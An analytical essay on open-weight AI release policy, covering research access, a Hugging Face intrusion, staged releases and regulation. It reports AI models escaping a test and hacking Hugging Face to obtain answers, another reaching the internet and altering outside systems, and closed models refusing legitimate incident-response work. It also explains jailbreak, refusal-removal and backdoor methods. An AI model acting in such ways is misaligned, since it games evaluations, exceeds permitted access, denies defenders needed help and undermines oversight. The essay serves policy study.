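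Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but it opposes a ban. Its signatories argue that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They want the government to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique. They cite no studies or figures for their safety claims.

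Most of the first signatories had a commercial reason to sign. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware to people who run models. Meta, Mistral and Reflection AI publish weights, Hugging Face hosts them, and Replit builds a product on other developers' models. Tom's Hardware writes that none of the 25 signatories sells access to a closed frontier model, but Microsoft resells OpenAI's closed models.

OpenAI was not among the first 25 signatories. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as absent on the afternoon of 24 July. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) then reported that OpenAI had signed but Google had not. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) says OpenAI and Google both joined over the weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The August list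 in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon, EleutherAI, DoorDash and Inferact.

OpenAI and Google earn their money mainly from closed models, so simple financial self-interest doesn't explain why they signed the letter. But both also publish some open-weight models, and the letter didn't commit them to anything. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

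Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He rejected two of the safety claims: that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, as do most of the signatories.

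### What researchers need

Much safety research doesn't require a model's weights, since anyone with an account can prompt a closed model. Other studies require looking inside a model, retraining it or searching its data.

| Research task | What it requires | Could a company allow it without publishing weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model's answers | An account | Yes, if its terms permit attacks |
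| See how further training changes behaviour | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Partly, within the limits of the service |
| Read or alter activations | Weights or a remote tool that exposes activations | Yes, in principle |
| Trace behaviour to its source | Weights, training data and preferably checkpoints | Only if it also opens the data |
| Test how well safeguards withstand tampering | Weights | Only for the attacks it agrees to |

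Academics have made discoveries on open models that companies then applied to their own. In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues, in a project led from Carnegie Mellon University, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which tested whether a program could find a meaningless string of text that would make a model comply with a dangerous request when added to it. They worked mainly on Vicuna, an academic model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama. Because they had the weights, they could calculate which changes to the string would most raise the probability of a reply that began by agreeing to help. The program tried several hundred promising changes at each step and kept the best.

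The method drew harmful answers from Vicuna for 99 of 100 requests. The researchers then tried strings developed on open models against closed ones, counting a request as a success if any of several strings worked. GPT-3.5 complied with nearly 90% of requests, GPT-4 with about half, Google's PaLM 2 with 66% and Claude 2 with 2.1%. Vicuna's training data included conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why OpenAI's models were so vulnerable. Anthropic's researchers have their own attack, which fills a long prompt with invented dialogues where an assistant complies with harmful requests. In 2024 they combined it with the earlier method, with mixed results.

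A second discovery concerned how models reach their answers. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of artificial neurons, known as an MLP, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In 2024 Jacob Dunefsky of Yale and Philippe Chlenski of Columbia, with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, trained substitutes for these blocks called transcoders. A transcoder has many more units than the block it replaces, but only a few are active at a time, so each is easier to interpret. In simplified form, training reduces

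‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ),

where x is the input to the block, T(x) is the transcoder's output, and the z's are the activations of its units, which are never negative. The first term makes the substitute behave like the original. The second keeps most units at zero, and λ sets how strongly.

Researchers can then calculate how much one unit contributes to another in a later layer. If the first unit's activation is 2, and the pattern it produces overlaps with the pattern the second unit responds to by 0.5 (their dot product), it adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the second unit's input. Dunefsky and colleagues built transcoders for GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as easy to interpret as the leading alternative.

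Anthropic extended the method in March 2025, using 30 million units to replace the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they saw units for Texas activate before the model answered "Austin". Replacing those units with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

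Both discoveries came from models that would be of little use to a terrorist or a hacker. Vicuna had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the largest Pythia model in the second study was smaller than either. The discoveries are therefore good evidence for publishing small models but weak evidence for publishing the most capable ones. But some problems may appear only in capable models. Bengio and colleagues say that a major practical challenge for safety testing is behaviour that undermines oversight, such as a model recognising that it is being tested and hiding what it can do. To find the cause of such behaviour inside a model, researchers need a model that behaves this way.

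Access to weights also helps researchers discover attacks. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single direction in the activations. The finding showed how shallow refusal training can be, but it also gave anyone with the weights a way to remove a model's refusals with little compute.

### Would controlled access do as well?

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The altered model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original never did. The service let the researchers find this effect, known as emergent misalignment, but not see what had changed inside GPT-4o. OpenAI's own staff later identified an internal feature they associated with a toxic persona. Other researchers reproduced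 the effect in Qwen models, whose open weights let them trace much of it to one direction in the activations.

A company could also let outside researchers read and change the activations of a closed model without giving them its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University, already offers this kind of access to large open-weight models that it runs on its own machines. A company might worry, though, that users would reconstruct parts of its closed model.

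Under controlled access, researchers would still depend on the company's permission. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a coding model used in about a hundred papers, but kept it available to researchers after complaints. A company may also be reluctant to give access to someone who wants to test an embarrassing hypothesis, whereas nobody had to approve Arditi's experiments. Controlled access could therefore replace open weights for many individual studies, but it is less suited to work that others must repeat years later or that the developer would prefer not to see.

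### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a data-processing machine, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion.

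The staff then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or credentials left its systems.

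*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 also detected the attack, but Hugging Face mentions the model only in connection with the later analysis. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on the company's second report, published on 27 July, dates the attack to 9–13 July and identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

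OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that two of its closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests. Keeping their weights private did not prevent the attack, and the defenders used an open-weight model that was weaker than the attacking models.

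The case shows that an open-weight model helped a defender when closed ones did not. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack, or how much worse the outcome would have been if the analysis had taken days. The analysis also had limits. Rob T. Lee reports, on a course page from the security training organisation SANS, that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't distinguish stray test code from real malware. Hugging Face has an interest in the story because its business is built around open models, but it cautioned that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

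Closed providers could have helped by approving Hugging Face in advance. OpenAI runs a trusted access programme, which relaxes its cyber safeguards for verified defenders, but it added Hugging Face only after the incident. Such programmes have other drawbacks. PromptArmor reports that Anthropic's covers its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, and that anyone who uses Fable 5 must accept logging and human review, which is awkward when the data contains customers' passwords. Lee advises companies to choose and test a cyber-capable open-weight model before they need one. (He co-wrote the post-mortem that his page promotes.)

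Smaller organisations would need enough memory to run the model. In comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without an expensive server could do the same, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would be enough. Four Sparks do have enough memory, with 512 GB in total, since GLM-5.2's roughly 753 billion parameters take up about 377 GB if each is stored in half a byte. Storing them at this lower precision might make the analysis less accurate, and the Sparks would be much slower than Hugging Face's machines.

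### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

One successful investigation doesn't show whether open release helps defence on balance. Attackers and defenders can both use a model to find a flaw in a program. An attacker then has to write an exploit and find a victim. A defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and distribute it, and then each user has to install it. Models speed up the early steps for both sides, but they do less to shorten delays in installation, such as when a hospital can't restart its computers for several days.

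The backlog of unrepaired flaws in open-source software was already large before the open-weight models of summer 2026. *Project Glasswing* (skybrian) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found an estimated 23,019 flaws in open-source projects, 6,202 of them serious, and that a shortage of people to assess and repair them was the bottleneck. On 8 June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to judge its figures. Some delay in disclosure is deliberate. Anthropic explains that finders conventionally wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner, to give users time to update.

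Many users don't update in time. Verizon (2026) found that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, making this the most common route for the first time in the report's 19 years. IT Brew's *By the numbers* gives the report's median time to patch a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting as 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11. If a model could turn a new fix into an exploit within a day, half of the organisations at that pace would be exposed for six weeks or more. The data come from 2025, before the strongest current models, so they don't show how AI has since changed patching times.

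Costs can also favour the attacker. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they must protect, while attackers can concentrate on one part. Suppose a thorough check costs $50 per system (an invented figure). A company with 1,000 systems would pay $50,000 to check them all, but an attacker might get in after checking 20, for $1,000. Software makers are in a better position. If a supplier spends the same $50,000 checking a program that 10,000 customers use, the cost is $5 per customer, and one fix protects everyone who installs it.

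Safety depends on who gets a model first as well as on how many people get it. Because open models lag behind closed ones in capability, defenders with early access to closed models have time to fix vulnerabilities, but closed programmes leave out many defenders, as Hugging Face found. An open release reaches those defenders and attackers at the same time. It helps a team investigating an intrusion right away, but it helps prevent intrusions only as fast as people install fixes.

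Defence against a biological attack is slower still. Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. Giving every laboratory the same model would not remove that delay. The benefits Hugging Face got from GLM-5.2 therefore do not show whether open release would favour attackers or defenders in biology.

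### Concentration of power

The argument that openness prevents a dangerous concentration of power depends on four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it great economic, political or military power.
2. Without open release, only a few companies or governments will control it.
3. People who download published weights gain enough of that power to act as a check on those few.
4. Spreading the power this way prevents more harm than it causes.

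In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI count the spread of control and influence among the main benefits of openness. People who can adapt a model don't have to accept one company's choices about its languages, values or price, though access alone doesn't give them influence over what the company builds next. But Seger and colleagues also argue that some future models may be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could pursue much of the same benefit in other ways, such as giving the public a say in how companies govern their models.

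The third premise is the weakest. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness leaves a few large companies in control of the most important resources, including computing power and data. Kimi K3's weights, for example, fill 1.56 TB, which fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and 2.3 TB of memory. A university with one such server could run one copy, while a company with 100,000 of the same chips could run 12,500. The company could also train a successor, which the university almost certainly could not. If developers then stopped releasing weights, the university's copy would soon be out of date.

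Few people need their own server to use an open-weight model, because many cloud companies can rent out the same one. That protects customers against a supplier that raises its prices or refuses to serve them. Open weights also offer some protection against governments. In June 2026, Forlini reports, the US government invoked export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government could not have switched off weights that people already had on their own machines. Open weights therefore reduce dependence on any one supplier, but this is a smaller benefit than preventing one company or state from becoming dominant.

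Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than its rivals and use it for military superiority or repression. He points out that a state might train the most dangerous model in secret, so opening other models would make little difference. Such a government could also download everyone else's weights while publishing none of its own. Openness works better against a dominant company that operates under the law, because competitors, customers and courts can act against it.

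The supply of open weights is concentrated, as the dominance of a few Chinese developers on OpenRouter shows. If these developers stopped publishing weights, their existing models would remain available, but users would have few equally strong new ones. On the fourth premise, nobody has found a convincing way to weigh the harm that many small groups might do with published weights against the harm of concentrated control, and disagreements about open release are often mainly about this.

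### Many eyes

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote of open-source software in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A case from March 2024 shows how this can work. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz, a free compression tool, and found that one of its maintainers had hidden a backdoor in it. Freund didn't work on xz, but he could inspect its files and show others what was wrong.

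Part of this also applies to models. Anyone with the weights can test a model and publish the results for others to check, without asking the developer. Japan's AI Safety Institute could rerun its test of GLM-5.3 with different settings and correct a badly misleading score. The comparison fails when someone tries to find the cause of a fault and repair it.

| Step | Open-source program | Open-weight model |
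|---|---|---|
| Read it | Programmers can follow the instructions | Researchers can interpret only a small part of the numbers |
| Find the cause | Often particular lines of code | Usually a pattern of behaviour, sometimes a feature or direction |
| Repair it | Change the lines and rerun the tests | Train the model further, which may change other behaviour |
| Combine repairs | Maintainers merge many people's changes | Separately fine-tuned versions may not combine well |
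| Check its origin | Rebuild the program from its source | Repeat the training, if the data and code are public and the money is available |

Deliberate sabotage is especially hard to find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can give a model a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. For certain simple kinds of model, even someone with the full weights couldn't detect it. This second result doesn't cover today's large language models, but it shows that publishing weights isn't always enough to expose a backdoor.

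Faults can go unnoticed for decades even in code that anyone can read. *Project Glasswing* (Kearns, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, a closed model, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that five million automated tests had missed. The model could find both flaws because the code was open. Publishing source code is a separate decision from publishing a model's weights, and the security record of open code is only partial evidence for releasing weights.

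Fully open models such as Pythia and Olmo come closer to open-source software. A researcher who finds odd behaviour can search the training data for a cause, then retrain without the suspect documents to see whether the behaviour disappears. This is affordable with a model as small as the smallest Olmicro. Nobody outside Moonshot could run that experiment on Kimi K3, because its training data is private, and few could afford to even if the data were public.

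## Deciding on a release: tests, stages and law

Developers have to decide about open release one model at a time. A careful developer first tests the altered versions of the model that an attacker could make, and compares the results with those of models anyone can already download. It then chooses how much access to give, releases the model, and looks for signs of misuse. Few developers take all these steps, and the law seldom requires them to.

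### Testing what an attacker would run

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, points out that developers of open-weight models have usually estimated the danger by counting how often the released model refuses unsafe requests. OpenAI therefore did the hostile training itself. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary for open-weight releases at the frontier and want developers to try other alterations too, such as merging the model with another or storing it at lower precision.

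Since nobody can test every combination, a developer has to choose which attackers to imitate. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and the best-resourced attackers have data and computing comparable to those of the model's original developer. Tests should cover more than what most people could do, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. People already publish models with refusals removed. It is less certain that anyone would pay for expensive training on a dangerous subject and then give the model away.

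A bad result from such a test is more informative than a good one. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep monitoring how people used that model, but a developer with an equally doubtful result for an open-weight model can't reverse its decision once it has released the weights.

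Outside reviewers can catch weak tests. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations about OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR believed that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. One of these asked for extra checks that the result on ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures, was robust. Much of the verdict depended on that result, because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests in which scores had not passed the baseline. OpenAI could reject any of the advice, but it gave METR its reasons when it did.

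Most developers do much less. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, miss risks that arise only when weights are public. They proposed practices in proportion to those risks and checked the families against four of them, numbered PE1 to PE4. One family met all four, and most met none. Casper and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their survey of ten families, where only OpenAI reported testing an altered model. The two reviews aren't fully independent, because Casper worked on both. GLM-5.3 and Beam were released too late to be included in either.

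### How much danger is too much?

Since a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many large companies have published frontier safety policies, in which they promise to take certain measures, up to withholding a model, if one of its dangerous abilities crosses a threshold. Zhang notes that these policies remain largely untested and that nobody knows whether companies would keep to them under pressure.

Tse and colleagues argue that the thresholds should be lower for open-weight models. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model without safeguards would succeed in 5% of harmful attempts, and that a closed service's safeguards would stop 90% of those successes, leaving 0.5%. An open-weight model would then need a success rate of 0.5% without safeguards to be equally safe for the public. If the closed service stopped only half of the successes, the open-weight model's rate could be 2.5%. How much lower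 the threshold should be therefore depends on how well closed safeguards work in practice.

The framework gives no such numbers. It recommends weighing together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could absorb the harm, so two developers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

The next step is to estimate marginal risk. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on this estimate. Models beyond the closed frontier would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while those well below it would need only simplified tests, which would save small developers a lot of work. However, once the frontier is dangerous, a model well below it can be dangerous too, so they also want developers to review the thresholds as capabilities accumulate. They want new tests after any material change in the data, post-training,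 tools or form of release. GLM-5.3 is a good argument for that rule, because post-training alone raised its ExploitBench score to more than double its predecessor's.

### Access short of publication

A developer that is unsure about publishing has other choices.

| Form of access | What outsiders receive | Can the developer end it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The model's answers | Yes | Outsiders need the developer's permission |
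| Sandbox | A place to experiment on the model without holding its weights | Yes | Someone has to run it and pay for it |
| Verified download | The weights, for approved people | Only by relying on their promises | One recipient can leak the weights |
| Public weights | The weights, for anyone | No | Nobody can withdraw them |

Verified downloads have a precedent in medicine. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which release genetic and health records only to approved researchers who meet security standards. However, Meta's first Llama model leaked even though downloads were restricted. Stricter checks might have delayed the leak, but the more researchers a scheme admits, the more likely one of them will be careless. A sandbox avoids this problem and is probably the better choice for a model that would be seriously dangerous to publish.

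### How Z.ai staged GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer opens access gradually. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes of the model over nine months. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 took two weeks.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its online service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) adds that Z.ai launched the model alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses it to scan code for flaws. *GLM-5.3*, on the German site KIberblick, reports that the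 company missed its announced date for the weights, which reached Hugging Face on 28 August.

A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia AI wrote its framework with Z.ai, so it isn't independent. Z.ai said that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to downloaded copies, because it is stored in the weights. Anthropic's testers later got past the model's safeguards in most of their attempts, so the delay did little to make the downloaded model safer.

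It could do more for defenders, who had two weeks to find flaws before attackers could download the model. But organisations also had to install the fixes. If they did so at a steady rate, with Verizon's median of 43 days, and if every fix were ready on the first day, the share still exposed after 14 days would be

0.5^(14/43) = 0.80.

Only a fifth would be safe by the time the weights came out, and reaching 90% would take about 143 days. A short delay mainly helps organisations that can repair their own software quickly, such as the security partners.

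Two weeks is also short for research. NTIA cites an estimate that substantial study of a model's effects on society takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 20 days after the weights appeared, and Japan's AI Safety Institute took another six weeks. By contrast, the British and American institutes reported on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due. A delay can inform the decision only if results arrive in time and the developer is still willing to stop. If the developer will release the weights regardless of what its partners find, the earlier stages give defenders some warning but don't help decide whether release is wise.

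### Two proposals for release rules

*Beyond the Binary* (Centre for Future Generations, Brussels, July 2025) and the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai (November 2026) both reject a simple choice between open and closed release.

| | Özcan and colleagues | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Developers, safety institutes, funders and governments | Developers of frontier open-weight models |
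| Who sets the limits | Safety institutes and outside experts, later perhaps a global standard | The developer, using "red lines" and "yellow lines" from an earlier framework |
| When to publish | When credible evidence shows that the risks can be managed | In the "green zone", where the risk is acceptable even after hostile changes |
| Doubtful cases | Verified downloads and sandboxes | "Yellow zone": staged release, restricted access or hosting |
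| The most dangerous models | Possibly never public | "Red zone": no release until a new evaluation |

As written, the two documents set similar standards of proof. A model belongs in the green zone only if a copy stripped of its safeguards or maliciously retrained would also be acceptable, which is about as hard to show as the safety that Özcan and colleagues demand. If Krueger is right about tests, anyone who applied either document strictly would release very few frontier models. Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might never get access to some models.

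They differ more over who decides. A company that applies the zones judges its own product, under pressure from rivals about to publish theirs. Özcan and colleagues illustrate the problem with private standards by comparing two models from May 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so both companies may have been right about their own models, but nobody outside could check. A safety institute would be more neutral, but the British and American ones can only advise, and Zhang finds no clear mechanism for turning an alarming test result into a decision to withhold weights.

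The yellow zone also has a weakness, since a structured release can still end with weights that anyone can download. GLM-5.3, which Tse and colleagues give as an example of a structured release, ended this way. Staging reduces the risk permanently only if the developer sometimes decides not to release the weights.

### Watching for misuse after publication

The developer can't see what people do with downloaded weights, so it has to look for indirect signs. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of similar closed services, testing altered copies posted on public sites and sharing warnings with other developers. These methods might reveal a common kind of fraud, but they would probably miss a small group that works in private. Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face struggles to find and remove models that break its rules, and that testing thousands of copies against attacks would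 take a lot of computing power. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can do little except warn people and help them defend themselves.

### Three decisions for a university group

Suppose a university group has written a new attention routine that makes training 10% faster. The routine contains no dangerous knowledge to test for and no safeguards to remove. The group should compare it with the software that chip makers and companies already have. Nvidia's own library caught up with FlashAttention-4 soon after its release. Restricting access to the code would achieve little, since a company could rewrite the method from the paper, so the group should normally publish it. The more practical danger is that someone slips malicious code into a library that thousands of companies install. To guard against this, the group should sign its releases, check contributions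 and give users a private way to report flaws. A group that objects to faster AI progress as such should decide whether to do the work at all before it starts.

Another group has built a test of whether models can write exploits. The group can imitate a hostile user by fine-tuning an open-weight model on the tasks and measuring whether it improves on *other* security tests. If it does, training on the tasks improves a general skill. The group should then compare that gain with the gain from training on public bug fixes. The test should use only flaws that most users have patched. The group could then publish the grading program and some of the tasks, and keep its solutions and the remaining tasks private to detect memorisation.

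The private part mustn't be too small. For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error of its score is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of tasks. That is 5 percentage points with 100 private tasks but 15 with 11, which is too much to distinguish memorisation from luck. For a set of only 41 flaws, like ExploitBench's, adding new ones over time would be better than splitting the set.

The biology model is the hardest case, and Evo 2 is a real example. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released it in February 2025 with researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Nvidia and elsewhere. Evo 2 is a language model for DNA that can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. It has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The team published the weights, data and training code. It had left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which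 include people, animals and plants, out of the training data, and it reported that the model performed poorly on these viruses as a result.

The developers had therefore built their safeguard into the data, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*. But an attacker can obtain the missing data more easily here, because the genomes are in public databases, whereas hazardous research papers are laborious to collect and label. In November 2025 James Black and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting related sequences it hadn't seen, and it gained some ability to recognise mutations that help the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 evade immunity. The restored ability was weak, with a score of 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. The experiment shows that the exclusion can be reversed,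 but not that the resulting model would be useful for a weapon.

A group in this position should run that experiment itself before it publishes, using the largest model and the best data it can get. If the retrained model adds little to existing virus-analysis tools, it is reasonable to publish the model with the virus data excluded. If it adds a lot, the group could publish a smaller model and host the largest in a sandbox. Excluding the data also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, who need predictions about these viruses. They could get verified access to a separate version trained on the virus data. Tse and colleagues mention an approach that might one day combine the two versions, in which developers confine selected knowledge to a removable module during training and withhold that module at release. So far it has worked only in small models.

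### American law

The United States has no general federal law that requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect better evidence and set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights became widely available. NTIA wrote its report under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

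The Trump administration has since created its own review. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Participation is officially voluntary, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the review "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses may face export controls. He writes that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, though the administration has published too little about it for this to be certain.

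MacCarthy attributes the omission partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The House chairmen's November report proposed restrictions again, but it has no legal force.

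Export controls work best before publication. They worked against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic still held the weights. American export rules generally don't cover software and information that anyone can obtain freely. They also restrict what Americans send abroad, so they do little to keep out weights from China. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying it with American technology without a licence. That may have made chips harder for Z.ai to get, but it didn't stop the company from publishing GLM-5.3.

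After a model's weights are published, American law can still restrict companies within its jurisdiction. MacCarthy points out that people usually download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a ban could apply to all these companies. It would matter most for models too large to run at home. KIberblick gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3, or about 2.3 bits for each of its 753 billion parameters. Two of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run a copy of that size slowly, so a ban on hosting would inconvenience a serious attacker but might not stop one.

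States have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Hardly any academic groups will have enough revenue to be covered by the New York law.

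### The EU and China

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models whether or not their weights are public. Developers of open-source models are exempt under Article 53 from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open-source if some commercial users need separate permission, so Kimi K3's licence probably wouldn't qualify.

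The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. For the larger Apertus 1.5 model this gives

6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion = 7.1 × 10²⁴,

or 71% of the limit. A university consortium could cross it with its next model. It would then have to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, even if it published everything.

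These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open weights are hard to monitor, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning later users. EU law also requires the burden on developers to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators can't apply this principle until researchers establish which tests are equally effective and which of those burden developers less. Such findings would matter a great deal to a university with a small staff.

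A company that alters a model can also take on duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it normally becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Anysphere's Composer 2 would be well over this threshold if computation rose in line with pre-training, since the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the total. But removing a model's refusals takes far less computation, so the people most likely to make a model dangerous fall below the threshold.

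China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues say the rules mainly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and address dangerous abilities that emerge in advanced models less. More recent guidance from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, deals with open models directly. Tse and colleagues report that, under this guidance, developers and open-source communities should agree common rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses. The committee issued a new version in September 2026. Neither the rules nor the guidance forbids companies from publishing capable models. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues wondered whether the government might eventually restrict releases to protect its strategic interests, but Chinese companies published their strongest open-weight models yet the following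 year.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

MacCarthy bases his case for regulation on a model's abilities, which don't depend on how a company sells it. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. He argues that it would make no sense to require less testing of the new version because anyone could download it. This is convincing as an argument for testing, and if anything, a model needs more testing when nobody can recall it.

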